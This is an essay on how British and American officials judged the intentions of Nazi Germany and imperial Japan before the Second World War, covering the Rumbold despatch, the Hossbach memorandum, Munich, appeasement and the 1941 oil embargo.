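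### Kissinger's warning

Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, discussed this part of the memorandum in the epilogue to *On China* (2011), where he asked whether the United States and China might repeat what happened between Britain and Germany. If a rival's growing power is a threat whatever its government intends, assurances are worthless and neither side can do much to avoid a confrontation. Kissinger saw an American "Crowe school" that considered China's successful rise incompatible with the American position in the Pacific, and Chinese nationalist writers whose ambitions seemed to confirm that view. He hoped instead for what he called co-evolution, in which each country would attend to its own needs, cooperate where it could and try to limit conflict.

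Kissinger had good reason to worry about Crowe's argument, but Crowe did not think conflict was inevitable. He advised Britain to accept German growth within limits, predicted that firmness would win German respect, and noted that direct friction had eased since Algeciras. Americans who reason like Crowe may well go further than he did. They could also repeat the mistake Grey made when he sent ministers Crowe's case against Germany but filed away the reply from Sanderson, who knew the same history.

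## Britain and Nazi Germany, 1933 to 1939

Crowe had to infer German aims from what German governments had done. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, British officials also had *Mein Kampf*. He had written most of the first volume in prison in 1924. Anyone who read German could find out what he had wanted when he wrote it, but it was much harder to tell whether he still wanted it.

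### What the embassy made of *Mein Kampf*

Horace Rumbold, the ambassador in Berlin, tried to explain Hitler's intentions in a long despatch of 26 April 1933. Anthony Eden later circulated it to Cabinet ministers in *The German Danger* (1936), a secret collection of British embassy reports. Rumbold thought Hitler's thesis was simple once stripped of its verbiage. In his reading, Hitler believed that nations had to fight to survive. Germany therefore had to bring together all the Germans of Europe, recover its lost provinces by force, and seek new land in Russia and the Baltic states. It should defeat its enemies one at a time, and could hope for only two allies, Britain and Italy.

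Rumbold argued that Hitler could be frank in *Mein Kampf* in 1925 because he was so far from power, and that he would probably be glad to suppress every copy now that he was in power. This is a good argument, but a politician with no prospects also has little reason to be practical. Rumbold admitted that nobody could be sure how far Hitler would act on such fantastic proposals, so he looked for evidence outside the book. He found it in the campaign against the Jews and in the new training schemes described by his military attaché, which would start with boys of twelve and produce a very large reserve for the army.

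Rumbold gave no weight to Hitler's speeches about peace. Germany needed quiet while it was weak, so Hitler would give such speeches whatever his real intentions were. They reminded Rumbold of Tirpitz, whose published papers described with some glee how he had kept the British calm while he built the German fleet.

German evidence supports Rumbold's assessment. On 3 February 1933, four days after taking office, Hitler told the army and navy commanders that Germany might use its recovered power to conquer living space in the east. According to one general's notes, he added that the years of rearmament would be the most dangerous, because France might attack before Germany was ready. Rumbold had described both the goal and the method without knowing of this talk. He was less accurate on details, such as his belief that the government meant to rearm without breaking the military training clauses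 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles. Hitler openly brought back conscription in March 1935.

Eric Phipps, who replaced Rumbold later in 1933, was less certain. That October, Germany walked out of the disarmament conference at Geneva and announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. Phipps listened to Hitler's broadcast about the decision and was struck by how sincere he sounded. Most observers in Berlin believed in Hitler's peaceful views, and Phipps kept only a "residue of scepticism". In November he doubted whether Hitler himself knew how far he was still the man who had written *Mein Kampf*. Phipps wrote that Britain could not treat Hitler only as the book's author, because it would then logically have to launch a preventive war. This was a reason to hope the book was out of date, but not evidence for it. He suggested binding Hitler with an agreement, which he thought some odd kink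 in Hitler's mind might even lead him to keep.

Phipps's report of January 1934 was better. He listed four German aims: union with Austria, changes to the eastern frontiers, an outlet to the south or east, and some colonies. He thought Hitler's predecessors had wanted much the same, but that Hitler would use different methods. In his view, Hitler would speed up if he met no real opposition, and a united front abroad could still stop him, though not for much longer. Phipps also guessed that Germany would not deliberately risk a war for at least ten years, but it invaded Poland five years and seven months later. As evidence for his guess, he had cited Hitler's new non-aggression declaration with Poland, which Hitler had signed even though it was unpopular in Germany. But an expansionist who needed a quiet eastern frontier while he rearmed would have signed it too.

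### The "ultimate potential enemy"

In February 1934 the Defence Requirements Committee, a group of senior officials and service chiefs, reported on Britain's defence needs. Japan was the more immediate worry, but the committee called Germany the "ultimate potential enemy" for long-range planning, as quoted in International School History's *The Ten Year Rule*. The committee was judging what Germany would be able to do in about five years, and a cautious planner could have reached the same conclusion without reading Hitler's writings. The Cabinet accepted this assessment more readily than the proposed spending. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, persuaded it to cut the army's share by about half and spend more on aircraft.

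Robert Vansittart, the permanent under-secretary at the Foreign Office and a member of the committee, wrote in May 1933 that the new regime would start another European war as soon as it felt strong enough. But he had already warned of a revival of the old German spirit in 1930, when Hitler was still in opposition, and he would probably have distrusted a much less dangerous government. His correct judgement of Hitler is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than Rumbold's despatch, which gave reasons specific to Hitler.

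By January 1936 Eden, the foreign secretary, had come round to a similar view. He told the Cabinet that Hitler's policy had followed "definite and pre-ordained lines" since 1933. He believed that Hitler meant to destroy the peace settlement and make Germany the dominant power in Europe again, and that the only doubt was what form and direction German expansion would take. Eden wanted faster rearmament, but also wanted to find out whether Britain could still reach a tolerable arrangement with Germany. Seven weeks later Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, where the peace treaty barred German forces. In August he wrote a memorandum demanding that the army be ready for action and the economy ready for war within four years.

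### The Hossbach memorandum

On 5 November 1937 Hitler met his war minister, his foreign minister and the heads of the three services for a little over four hours. He asked them to treat what he said as his testament if he died. His military adjutant, Hossbach, wrote an account of the meeting five days later (*Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services*, 1937).

Hitler argued that 85 million Germans had too little land. They could not feed themselves from their own soil, and they could not rely on imports because Britain dominated the sea routes. Germany therefore needed farmland in Europe and could get it only by force. It had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its lead in armaments would shrink after that. It might act sooner if civil strife paralysed the French army or if France went to war with another country. Hitler thought a war between France and Italy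 might come as early as 1938. Germany would then seize Austria and Czechoslovakia. He expected the two countries to provide men for about twelve new divisions and, if three million of their inhabitants could be made to leave, food for five or six million people. He believed that Britain almost certainly, and France probably, had already written off the Czechs.

Hitler's plan to take the whole of Czechoslovakia and drive out two million of its people is strong evidence that he had expansionist aims by late 1937. A leader who only wanted to bring Germans into Germany would have had no reason to plan this.

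The Hossbach memorandum is much weaker evidence of a timetable. The opportunities Hitler described for 1938, a French civil war or a war between France and Italy, did not arise, and Germany took Austria and Czechoslovakia without them. He mentioned Russia, the main target of expansion in *Mein Kampf*, only as a country that might interfere. He also had a reason to exaggerate. Wright and Stafford's *A Blueprint for World War* explains that the service chiefs had asked for the meeting because a steel shortage was holding up their programmes. Speaking about Germany's destiny was one way to avoid that dispute. The record itself is also less reliable because Hossbach wrote it from memory.

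Some evidence from outside the speech suggests that Hitler was serious. The war minister, Werner von Blomberg, and the head of the army, Werner von Fritsch, objected repeatedly that Germany must not end up fighting Britain and France, which they would hardly have done if they had not taken him seriously. In December the armed forces rewrote their plans to put an attack on Czechoslovakia first. By early February 1938 Blomberg, Fritsch and the foreign minister had lost their posts. However, Hitler used scandals as a pretext for removing the two soldiers, and it is uncertain whether the three removals were linked to the meeting.

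In *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that Hitler had no blueprint, wanted much the same things as earlier German statesmen, and took advantage of other leaders' mistakes. *Nazi aggression* (Hogrefe, 2011) reviews the debate that followed. Taylor's best point was that Hitler's speculations of November 1937 bore hardly any relation to how the war began. Hugh Trevor-Roper replied that Hitler saw himself as a thinker as well as a politician, and had held to the aims of *Mein Kampf* since the 1920s. Alan Bullock combined the two views, arguing that Hitler's aims never changed but that he was opportunistic about methods and had no timetable.

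Taylor denied that Hitler had a plan and Trevor-Roper insisted that he had a goal, so they were largely arguing about different things. Taylor granted that Hitler intended Germany to become the dominant power in Europe, which is nearly what Eden had told the Cabinet in 1936. British ministers could know that this was dangerous without finding a timetable. But if Hitler improvised, his next move depended partly on what other governments let him do, as Phipps had seen in 1934, and the British could not have discovered it in advance however closely they studied him.

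### Munich and Prague

Nevile Henderson, who became British ambassador in Berlin in the spring of 1937, thought that Britain could accept German predominance in central and eastern Europe if it came about peacefully. He believed that moderates and extremists were competing to influence Hitler, and that British threats would help the extremists. In effect, he saw Germany as an insecure state that Britain might frighten into aggression. Lord Halifax, soon to replace Eden as foreign secretary, visited Hitler on 19 November 1937 and told him that Britain could accept peaceful changes in Austria, Czechoslovakia and the port of Danzig. Two weeks earlier, Hitler had told his commanders that Britain had written off the Czechs, and Halifax's remarks gave him good reason to think so.

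One episode gives Henderson's view some support. On the weekend of 20–21 May 1938, false reports of German troop movements led Britain and France to warn Germany not to attack Czechoslovakia. According to a German draft plan from that week, Hitler did not intend to attack in the near future without provocation. Foreign newspapers reported that he had backed down. On 30 May he signed a new version of the plan, which described his decision to smash Czechoslovakia as unalterable and required his forces to be ready by 1 October. The warning probably hastened his plans to attack, but he had described the goal to his commanders six months earlier.

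Henderson was wrong about the moderates. The Germans who most wanted to stop Hitler that summer were conservatives and army officers around Ludwig Beck, the chief of the army staff. They sent messages asking Britain to stand firm. Chamberlain, prime minister since May 1937, compared them to the exiled Jacobites who had plotted at the French court and discounted what they told him.

Chamberlain flew to meet Hitler at Berchtesgaden on 15 September. He wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but thought he was a man who would keep his word, and he told the Cabinet that Hitler's objectives were strictly limited. Keren Yarhi-Milo's study of British assessments emphasizes how much weight Chamberlain gave such personal impressions. A week later, at Godesberg, Chamberlain brought Hitler agreement to hand over the Sudetenland, the mainly German border region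 of Czechoslovakia. Hitler said this was no longer enough and demanded immediate military occupation. His refusal was better evidence of his aims than Chamberlain's impression of him, because it suggested that he wanted more than the Sudetenland. It helped turn Halifax against a deal on those terms, but Chamberlain told colleagues that he had gained some influence over Hitler. At Munich on 30 September, Britain, France and Italy agreed to a slightly slower transfer. Three weeks later, Hitler ordered his forces to prepare to destroy what remained of Czechoslovakia.

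Chamberlain's mistake was easier to make than it now looks. The Rhineland, Austria and the Sudetenland all had German populations, so Germany would have moved into them whether it wanted only to unite Germans or to conquer other peoples as well. The occupation of Prague on 15 March 1939 was clearer evidence of conquest, because the Czechs were not Germans. Even so, Chamberlain had already had fair warning from *Mein Kampf*, Rumbold's despatch and Hitler's demands at Godesberg.

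Few people in London expected the move on Prague when it came. In February Henderson had reported that Hitler was planning no adventures for the moment. Chamberlain's first statement to Parliament was mild, but in a speech on 17 March he asked whether the move was a step towards dominating the world by force. On 31 March he promised to support Poland if Germany threatened its independence.

By now the British had judged Germany's goal correctly but were wrong about its next move. Rumours had persuaded ministers that Germany might attack Poland or Romania within days. But on 25 March Hitler told the head of his army that he did not want to take Danzig by force yet, because he feared this would lead Poland to ally with Britain. On 3 April, after Britain had made its promise and Poland had rejected his terms, he ordered preparations for an attack on Poland.

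### Misreading or buying time

*Wishful Thinking or Buying Time* (Ripsman and Levy, 2008) argues that British leaders appeased Hitler mostly to gain time, not in a naive attempt to satisfy him, as most people remember it. It defines appeasement as sustained, one-sided concessions meant to avoid war at least for a while, and distinguishes three purposes: to settle the rival's grievances, to quieten a lesser threat in order to face a greater one, or to gain time to arm and find allies. In Ripsman and Levy's view, British leaders understood the Nazi menace and expected a war eventually. They believed that the military balance had moved in Germany's favour by 1936 and that rearmament would move it back by the end of the decade. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) continued the debate in *Correspondence*.

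Rearmament does not show whether British ministers distrusted Hitler, because a government that trusted him only moderately would also have wanted some protection. War plans are also weak evidence, because military staffs routinely plan for wars they do not expect. The Chiefs of Staff Sub-Committee had its planners study a war arising from German aggression in 1939, but it called its own assumption about who would fight arbitrary. Actions that ministers would have taken only if they trusted Hitler, or only if they did not, are more useful evidence.

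| Evidence | If ministers misread Hitler | If they were buying time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private forecasts | Hope of a lasting settlement | War expected later | Vansittart wanted diplomacy to hold Germany off until 1939. Chamberlain hoped for a settlement. |
| Army and allies | Little urgency | An army for the continent and close planning with France | Britain put off both until early 1939. |
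| After Munich | Relief | All possible speed | Britain ordered more fighters, but Chamberlain resisted a wider expansion. |
| After Prague | Shock and a change of policy | Little surprise | Policy changed in just over two weeks. |
| When Britain took a stand | When ministers changed their minds about Hitler | When the forces were ready | March 1939, with rearmament unfinished. |

The first row shows why neither explanation fits everyone. Vansittart was plainly buying time. At the end of 1936 he wrote that the Foreign Office had to hold the situation until at least 1939. Military advisers used similar reasoning in September 1938, when General Hastings Ismay argued that if war had to come, Britain would do better to fight it in six to twelve months, with stronger air defences. (Germany used the interval too, and acquired the Czech army's weapons. But whether the delay paid off is a different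 question from why ministers wanted it.)

Chamberlain does not seem to have been buying time for a war he expected. On 31 October 1938, a month after Munich, he complained in Cabinet that people were putting a false emphasis on rearmament, as though the Munich agreement had made a bigger programme necessary. He would not have said this if he had been playing for time. The remark is also stronger evidence than anything his defenders said after 1939, when they had every reason to claim that he had been.

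The army is harder to interpret. According to Gibbs's *Grand Strategy*, the official history of British rearmament, British strategy aimed at isolation from the continent until the last few months of peace, and the Chiefs of Staff substantially supported appeasement. This looks odd for a country preparing to fight Germany beside France. Christopher Layne's explanation is that Chamberlain was relying on fighters, bombers and the navy to convince Hitler that he could not win quickly and would lose a long war. If so, Chamberlain was trying to deter Hitler cheaply while he looked for a settlement, which means he neither trusted him completely nor was waiting to fight him. His mistake, on this account, was to think that Hitler would accept a settlement.

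On balance, the officials and service chiefs supported appeasement to buy time, while Chamberlain and Henderson supported it in 1938 because they misread Hitler. Jeffrey Record, an American defence analyst, counts the failure to grasp Hitler's ambitions as one of several causes of appeasement, which seems about right. He also calls Hitler unappeasable, and if so, no concession could have brought a lasting settlement. But even if Chamberlain had shared Vansittart's view, he might still have given way in September 1938, because Britain's air force would have been no stronger.

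### How Hitler read London and Paris

Hitler made the opposite mistake a year later. On 23 May 1939 he told his commanders that he would attack Poland at the first suitable opportunity, but that he first had to isolate it so that he would not have to fight the West at the same time. By 22 August, with a Soviet pact about to be signed, he thought Poland was isolated. He told his commanders that the British and French leaders he had seen at Munich were little worms, that Britain could not reach Poland to help it, and that Britain had refused to lend Poland the money it had asked for.

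Chamberlain tried to convince Hitler that Britain would fight. In a letter that Henderson delivered on 23 August, he wrote that the Soviet pact did not change Britain's obligation to Poland. He recalled the claim that Britain might have prevented the war of 1914 by making its position clearer, and said there should be no such misunderstanding this time. On 25 August Britain signed a formal alliance with Poland, and Mussolini told Hitler that Italy was not ready to fight. That evening Hitler called off the attack he had ordered for the next morning. He spent several days trying to detach Britain from Poland, then attacked on 1 September. His interpreter, Paul Schmidt, remembered that Hitler sat silent when he heard the British ultimatum on the 3rd, and then asked his foreign minister, "What now?" Britain and France declared war that day.

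Hogrefe reports Bullock's view that Hitler did not want to fight Britain and France in 1939, but wanted small wars of plunder first and the large war by 1943. If Bullock is right, Hitler seriously misread Britain and France, but he had evidence for his view. He had judged correctly in 1937 that Britain would not fight for the Czechs, and the same prime minister was still in office. Britain's failure to give Poland a loan was also reasonable evidence, since a state that means to defend an ally will usually pay to arm it. But Britain had introduced conscription that spring, for the first time in peacetime, which was expensive and unpopular with the Labour opposition. Hitler missed that his own march into Prague had changed Chamberlain's opinion of him, so Chamberlain's conduct at Munich was no longer a guide to what he would do.

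Hitler was right in one respect, because Britain and France declared war but did almost nothing to help Poland while it fell. On 22 August 1939 he told his commanders that he was getting older and that the German economy could hold out for only a few more years, so he may have been willing to risk war whatever he believed about British and French intentions. The best evidence that British intentions mattered to him is that he called off the attack on Poland on 25 August, though this delayed the war by only six days.

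## America, Britain and Japan, 1931 to 1941

Hitler's main mistake about Britain in 1939 was misjudging how it would react to his next move. American officials made a similar mistake about Japan in 1941. By then most of them understood that Japan's leaders wanted to dominate East Asia, but many assumed that Japan would never fight the United States over the region, because Japan would lose. Japan's leaders attacked even though they also expected to lose a long war.

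### Manchuria and China

On 18 September 1931 officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria, in north-east China, blew up a section of their own railway, blamed the Chinese, and began to occupy the region without orders from Tokyo. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, hoped that the foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, who had worked with the Western powers through much of the 1920s, would restrain the army. Stimson wrote in his diary that he wanted the Japanese to know he was watching them, but in a way that helped Shidehara and not the nationalists. He judged Shidehara's intentions correctly but overestimated his power to restrain the army, and the cabinet fell in December.

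In January 1932 Stimson announced that the United States would not recognise gains made by force. Britain did not join him, and the Foreign Office said it relied on Japan's promises to keep Manchuria open to foreign trade. Within about three years Manchukuo, the puppet state Japan set up there, had introduced an oil monopoly that drove out the Western companies. Stimson had also considered economic sanctions, but President Hoover rejected them. Refusing recognition required almost no sacrifice from the United States, so it gave Tokyo little evidence of what the Americans might do later.

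Japan went to war with China in July 1937. Stanley Hornbeck, who had run the State Department's Far Eastern division since 1928, became an adviser to Cordell Hull, the secretary of state since 1933. Hornbeck had taught in China as a young man and had long favoured economic pressure on Japan. Joseph Grew had been the American ambassador in Tokyo since 1932, and Robert Craigie arrived as British ambassador in September 1937. Craigie thought that moderates could regain control of Japanese policy if British concessions showed that moderation brought results.

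In July 1940 Britain made a concession of the kind Craigie favoured by closing the Burma Road, a supply route to the Chinese government, for three months. In September Japanese troops entered northern Indochina and Japan signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy. The concession had not moderated Japan's conduct, but it was a weak test of whether concessions could, because Germany had just defeated France and the Netherlands, and their Asian colonies would have tempted even a fairly cautious Japanese government.

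### What the Tripartite Pact meant

Each member of the Tripartite Pact promised to help the others if they were attacked by a country not yet in the war, which almost certainly meant the United States. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) describes how the pact seemed to confirm Washington hardliners' view that Japan was carrying out part of an Axis plan for world conquest. In fact, the Axis powers barely coordinated. Germany did not warn Japan before invading the Soviet Union, and Japan did not tell Germany that it planned to attack the American fleet.

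According to *Discussion With Japan 1941*, Hull told a congressional committee in January 1941 that Japan had broad plans to dominate the whole western Pacific. He pointed to Japan's own actions in Manchuria, its naval build-up and its war in China. In April, Hornbeck argued in *Memorandum by the Adviser on Political Relations (Hornbeck)* that a nation committed to expansion by force would not give it up within a few months or even a few years, and that failure would first have to convince it that the effort was futile.

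Grew thought that Japanese aims depended more on events. In September 1940 he recommended a strong policy because army circles in Tokyo saw Germany's victories as a golden opportunity to expand. A year later, in a telegram the State Department later published, he called Japan's pact with Germany a miscalculation. He wrote that Japan had joined it for security against Russia, that Germany's invasion of Russia had removed that benefit, and that Tokyo was now trying to get out of a dangerous position.

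Hornbeck was not persuaded. In a September 1941 memorandum, also printed by the State Department, he noted that Japan's latest proposal would let it stay in the alliance and decide for itself when to act with its partners. He was right that Tokyo had conceded little. Grew was right that some Japanese leaders regretted the pact, but their regret did not show that Japan had stopped wanting an empire.

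Stimson, who had returned to office as secretary of war in 1940, argued in a memorandum that October that Japan took American restraint for weakness and yielded when the United States spoke clearly and acted boldly. One of his historical examples was Japan's withdrawal from Siberia after the First World War. But Japan stayed in Siberia until 1922, two years after the American troops had left, and it had its own good reasons to leave, including the cost.

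### How a freeze became an oil embargo

The United States ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940. It banned exports of aviation petrol and some scrap iron in July, then all scrap iron in September, and added iron ore, steel, copper and other metals over the winter. Roosevelt let exports of ordinary oil continue because, as he told Hull in October 1940, he thought that cutting them off would force Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies, the only other convenient supplier large enough to meet its needs.

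In July 1941 Japan demanded bases in southern Indochina, from which its forces could reach Malaya and the Indies, from the French government at Vichy. Roosevelt asked the navy for advice, and on 22 July he received a study by Admiral Turner, its planning chief. According to *The War Reaches America*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, Turner advised against an embargo because it would probably bring an early Japanese attack on Malaya and the Indies, and possibly involve the United States in a Pacific war.

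Roosevelt chose a measure that looked milder. His *Executive Order 8832* (1941), only a few lines long, added China and Japan to the countries covered by an existing order that froze foreign assets. It does not mention oil. The White House (1941) said that the government now controlled all trade and financial dealings involving Japanese interests. *Time* reported that the freeze did not automatically stop trade, and compared it to a loaded gun pointed at Japan.

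A Japanese importer now needed both an export licence to buy oil and a release of frozen dollars to pay for it, according to Friar Musings' blog post *The Financial Freeze* (2026). At the start of August the US government banned exports of the better grades of fuel and limited the rest to pre-war quantities, so officially Japan could still buy some oil. Roosevelt wanted to keep it that way. He told Harold Ickes, his interior secretary, that he would put a noose around Japan's neck and give it a jerk now and then.

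Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, was the most influential member of the committee that controlled the dollars. He had wanted harsh sanctions for years. According to Jonathan Utley, the committee kept finding reasons to delay releasing the money without openly refusing. No oil moved, and Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes the result as a total embargo in all but name. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too. Record estimates that Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade as a result.

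Roosevelt found out after he returned from meeting Churchill off Newfoundland in August, and he let it stand. Record suggests that Roosevelt may have thought a reversal would look like retreat, that war was coming anyway, or that he needed the hardliners' support for his policy in Europe. The historian Waldo Heinrichs connects American policy to the war in Russia, because Roosevelt badly wanted the Soviet Union to survive and a Japan short of oil was less likely to attack Siberia.

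American leaders disagreed about how Japan would react. Acheson later recalled the feeling that no rational Japanese could think an attack on the United States would bring anything but disaster. Stimson thought the Japanese had too much good sense to start such a war. General George Marshall and Admiral Harold Stark, the heads of the army and navy, told their Pacific commanders that they did not expect an immediate hostile reaction to the freeze. Roosevelt had ordered a limited measure and thought a total embargo would probably lead to war, but the officials who turned the measure into a total embargo thought it would not.

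### The timetable in Tokyo

Japan had decided to move south before the freeze. On 2 July a conference in the emperor's presence approved the plan for bases in southern Indochina. Its policy paper called for preparing for war with Britain and the United States, and said that the possibility of such a war would not deter Japan. Yoshimichi Hara, who spoke for the emperor on these occasions, wanted to attack the Soviet Union instead, but the conference postponed that decision.

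American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic cipher, and *Washington v Tokyo* lists the message that told Japan's embassy in Berlin about the conference. But Tokyo told its diplomats only part of what the conference had discussed. On 5 July the US Navy was confident that Japan's main effort would be against Russia, at the end of the month or after a Soviet collapse. In late September Army intelligence still expected an attack on Siberia, and it recommended more pressure on Japan as the best way to gain time.

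Japan had southern ambitions before the freeze, but the freeze limited the time it had to act on them. Japan imported about 90% of its oil, 75–80% of it from the United States. Its stocks would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates, and less if it fought. JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical records, notes that the army grew more afraid of running out of resources, and that the war minister told students on 12 September to economise.

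Officials in Tokyo disagreed about how long Japan's fuel would last. At the conference of 6 September Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the planning board, warned that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942 even with strict limits on civilian use. Two months later Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, said the armed forces had enough for two years. Suzuki may have been pressing for a decision as well as making a forecast, but on either estimate Japan could not wait indefinitely.

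The September conference agreed to prepare for war while talks went on, and to decide on war if the talks showed no promise by early October. Prince Konoe, the prime minister, hoped to settle matters with Roosevelt in person. Tojo, then his war minister, refused to take the army out of China, and Konoe resigned on 16 October. On 1 November the leading ministers and service chiefs set 30 November as the deadline for diplomacy. An imperial conference confirmed the deadline on 5 November, and another gave final approval for war on 1 December. Morton remarks in *Japan's Decision for War* that few decisions in history are as well documented.

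The conference records that Nobutaka Ike translated in 1967 include Suzuki's oil budget for a war. He started with a stock of 8.4 million kilolitres, of which 1.5 million was a reserve, and expected most of the new supply to come from captured wells in the Indies. His figures, in millions of kilolitres, were:

| Year of war | New supply | Demand | Left at the end of the year, not counting the reserve |
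|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 5.2 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| Third | 5.3 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

At the second year's rate of use, 0.15 million kilolitres would have lasted eleven days, a very thin margin for a plan that depended on oil wells Japan had not yet taken. But if Japan neither fought nor reached an agreement, it would have hardly any new oil.

The naval balance was also shifting against Japan, so if war was coming, its planners had good reason to want it soon. Record reports that Japan's naval tonnage was about 70% of America's in late 1941, and that its planners expected this to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

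American plans for deterrence required a few months without conflict, but Tokyo thought it could not wait that long. Marshall and Stark were sending heavy bombers to the Philippines. The Marshall Foundation's *So Little Time* (2014) describes their hope that the force could threaten Japanese operations by mid-December and might be a deciding factor in deterring Japan by February or March. On 5 November they advised Roosevelt not to send Japan an ultimatum. Edwin Layton, who had been the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, later argued that the build-up made striking first more attractive to Japan.

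### How Tokyo read the United States

A paper for the September conference called conflict with the United States historically inevitable. It argued that any concession would only give the Americans time to arm and demand more, until Japan submitted to them completely. Hara feared that if Japan gave in, it would lose gains going back to its war with China in 1894–95. These fears had some basis, because the United States had never recognised Manchukuo and nobody could promise that it would stop at the demands it was making in 1941.

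Still, Japanese leaders misjudged Roosevelt in 1941. He wanted to concentrate on Germany and avoid a war in the Pacific. The oil embargo looked like a deliberate attempt to cripple Japan, and Acheson more or less meant it as one, but Roosevelt had not ordered it. Japanese leaders could not see this, and they had little reason to care once he decided to leave the embargo in place, because Japan was cut off from American oil either way.

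The Japanese navy believed that Britain and the United States were inseparable, so that an attack on Malaya or the Indies would mean war with the Americans too. It was right about Roosevelt, who promised the British ambassador a few days before Pearl Harbor that the United States would fight in that case. But only Congress could declare war, and in August the House of Representatives had extended conscription by a single vote. Jeffrey Record finds no sign that Japan's leaders appreciated how much trouble they could have caused Roosevelt by leaving American territory alone.

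Japan's leaders were worst at judging American resolve. The September paper said that Japan could hardly expect the United States to surrender, but expressed the hope that early victories or a British defeat would change American public opinion. Rear Admiral Tasuku Nakazawa thought that the Americans, as a nation of immigrants, lacked unity, treated war as a sport, and would lose heart after one heavy blow. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet and had lived in the United States, thought the Americans would keep fighting as long as Japan was winning. The army, which had never properly studied the United States as an enemy, left the question to the navy.

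Japan had some evidence for its view, since Americans were divided in 1941. But they were divided over whether to enter a war when their own country had not been attacked, and Japan was planning to attack it. The attack removed most of the opposition to fighting.

### Grew's warning and Hornbeck's odds

In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, dated 3 November, Grew (1941) challenged the idea that sanctions would keep the peace. Many American economists had predicted that Japan would soon run out of money and materials and collapse as a military power. Grew answered that they had unconsciously assumed Japan would keep its capitalist system. Japan had lost most of its trade, but the government had responded by tightening its control of the economy, and the collapse had not come.

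Grew thought that if the talks failed, Japan would probably risk "national hara-kiri" to make itself proof against embargoes rather than yield to foreign pressure. He warned that war might come suddenly. Without advocating appeasement, he wanted the American government to decide first whether its aims in Asia were worth a war, because it could not safely assume that sanctions would prevent one.

Grew was right about what Japan would do, but his explanation was weaker. He attributed Japan's behaviour to national temperament, writing that Japanese sanity could not be measured by American standards of logic. An American planner with eighteen months of oil and a shrinking share of the naval balance might have reasoned much as Suzuki did. Scott Sagan's *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988) makes this argument and describes a long and agonised debate in Tokyo over two repugnant alternatives.

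Hornbeck had drawn the opposite conclusion from Japan's weakness. In a late-summer memorandum to Hull, he wrote that Japan was in no position to attack the Russians, the British and Dutch, or the United States with any expectation of success. That was largely true, at least of a long war. In the autumn he dismissed a younger diplomat's fear that Japan might fight out of desperation over the embargo.

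On 26 November Hull gave the Japanese envoys a note that asked Japan to withdraw its forces from China and Indochina. The next day Hornbeck wrote down his expectations as bets. He offered five to one against war between the two countries by 15 December, three to one against war by 15 January, and even money on war by 1 March. (Some later accounts conflate these and say he offered five to one against war by March.) The odds imply a 17% chance of war by mid-December, 25% by mid-January and 50% by March. Japan attacked ten days after he wrote them down.

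Hornbeck thought war as likely as not within about three months. One bad result cannot show that his 17% forecast was unreasonable. His reasons are easier to criticise, because he wrote in the same memorandum that the Japanese government did not intend or expect to fight immediately, although it had set a deadline three days away. Others were more worried. G-2 (1941), the army's intelligence branch, had written on 2 November that Japan was reluctant to fight the United States but that its situation demanded action. On the day of Hornbeck's bets, Marshall and Stark's *Memorandum for the President* (1941) listed the Philippines among the places Japan might attack if the talks failed. Two days later, Hull told the British ambassador that diplomacy was virtually over and that Japan might move suddenly (State Department, *Memorandum by the Secretary of State*, 1941).

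An example with invented numbers shows how someone could be right about Japan's aims and its chances in a war and still get its reaction wrong. Suppose Japan's leaders valued keeping their empire at 100 and losing it in a war at 0. If submitting to American terms was worth 40 to them, they would fight only if they saw a better than 40% chance of success. If submitting was worth 5, a 10% chance would be enough. Hornbeck and Acheson were about right that the chance was low, but they wrongly assumed that Japan would find submission tolerable.

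An aggressor that cares enough about its goal may take a desperate risk when it sees that it is failing, particularly if it can act now but not later. Hornbeck thought that a committed aggressor would stop instead. Knowing that a rival is expansionist is therefore not enough to predict what it will do. In Japan's case, an official also had to know its fuel stocks, its shipbuilding forecasts and what its leaders thought they could survive at home.

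### Whether the embargo deterred or provoked

In *Going to War with Japan* (1985), Utley argues that officials turned a more limited policy into a full embargo, believing that toughness would prevent a war. Sagan sees a failure of deterrence on both sides, since each government's threats gave the other reasons to act. Record blames Japanese aggression for the war as a whole, but thinks the embargo provoked the attack because the Americans were asking Japan to give up its empire in return for trade.

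Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Craft of International History* (2006), doubts that Acheson could have made policy without Roosevelt's knowledge. Roosevelt had said more than once that cutting off the oil would mean war, and he had ample time to restore it. Trachtenberg therefore sees the embargo as Roosevelt's choice, and suspects that he accepted conflict with Japan partly because it could bring the United States into the war against Germany. Record's evidence fits the claim that Roosevelt chose the embargo fairly well. The suggested motive is much more speculative, since the pact did not oblige Hitler to join a war that Japan had started.

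Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) puts more weight on what Japan expected from trade. Japan became more dangerous as its leaders lost hope of buying what they needed, and Copeland thinks Roosevelt tightened the economic pressure to keep Japan from attacking Russia. If that was the purpose, the embargo may have worked. On 9 August 1941 the Japanese army gave up on attacking the Soviet Union that year. Stubborn Soviet resistance was another reason, and the two are hard to separate.

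In *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987), Michael Barnhart traces the conflict to army officers who concluded from Germany's defeat in 1918 that a great power had to supply itself. Their wars of conquest were meant to end Japan's dependence on imports, but the fighting used up so much material that this dependence grew. On this account, American sanctions threatened the drive for self-sufficiency at its weakest point, its continued need for imports, and no Japanese government was likely to accept permanent dependence.

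Edward Miller's *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007) focuses on money rather than oil. With its dollars frozen, Japan could not easily pay neutral countries either, which made the freeze harsher than a ban on a single American commodity. The distinction between slowing a rival and cutting it off also comes up in arguments about American controls on chip exports to China.

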